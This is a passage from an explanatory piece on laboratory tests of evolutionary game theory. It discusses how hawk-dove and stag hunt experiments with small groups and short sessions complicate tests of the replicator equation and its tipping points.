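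People in the dove groups were less consistent than those in the hawk groups. At κ = 1, more than 99 per cent of the hawk group played hawk in five of the six sessions, but in several sessions almost 20 per cent of the dove group played it too. Benndorf and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to push both groups to the other equilibrium, in which the dove group would play hawk and the hawk group dove. At κ = 0.8 these attempts sometimes succeeded, and in some sessions the groups swapped roles several times.

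### What small groups and short sessions hide

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that random variation averages out and no individual affects the overall mix, which is far from true of a group of eight. If each of eight people chose stag with probability 0.8, the mixed equilibrium of Battalio's games, all eight would choose it in 17 per cent of rounds, and four or fewer would in about 6 per cent. A group can therefore cross the threshold by luck, as the three groups that ended at all-stag may have done. Such crossings are not evidence against the mixture's instability, but they make the threshold harder to locate.

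In a small group, people may also give up points now to change what others do later. In Battalio's experiment, each person met each of the other seven about 11 times. Suppose one person hunts stag alone until the whole group joins in. In the small-penalty game, that person gives up 12 points a round at first and then earns an extra 33 a round, so they come out ahead if the others join within the first 55 of the 75 rounds. The limit is 41 rounds in the medium-penalty game and only 8 in the large-penalty game.

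The incentive to lead is therefore strongest in the game where people chose stag most often. It may explain some of the differences that the replicator equation does not, though one person alone could hardly get seven others to switch to stag. The pooled data fit this explanation. Where the threshold was 80 per cent, Dal Bó and colleagues found that people chose stag more often when the same pairs could expect to meet more times. In their own experiment no pair met twice, so leading would have had less effect on later partners, and people chose stag less often.

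Changing partners every round weakens this motive but requires large groups or short sessions. With perfect strangers matching, where no pair meets twice, a group of 16 can play at most 15 rounds. Groups near the threshold move slowly, so they may not get far in 15 rounds. Friedman's two-population results show how misleading a short session can be.

The experiments also provide little evidence to distinguish the replicator equation from other rules under which the better-paid action spreads, because with two actions and one population these rules differ only in speed. Oprea and colleagues point out that when almost everyone chooses the same action, change should be slow under the replicator equation and quick under other rules, but their experiment produced almost no data on such states.

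In the stag hunt experiments, people chose their own first action, so groups that started with more stag hunters may have been more trusting or patient throughout. The hawk-dove experiment avoided this problem by assigning first actions at random. Using the same method in a stag hunt, with large groups and starting shares of stag hunters just above and just below the threshold, would test the tipping point more directly.
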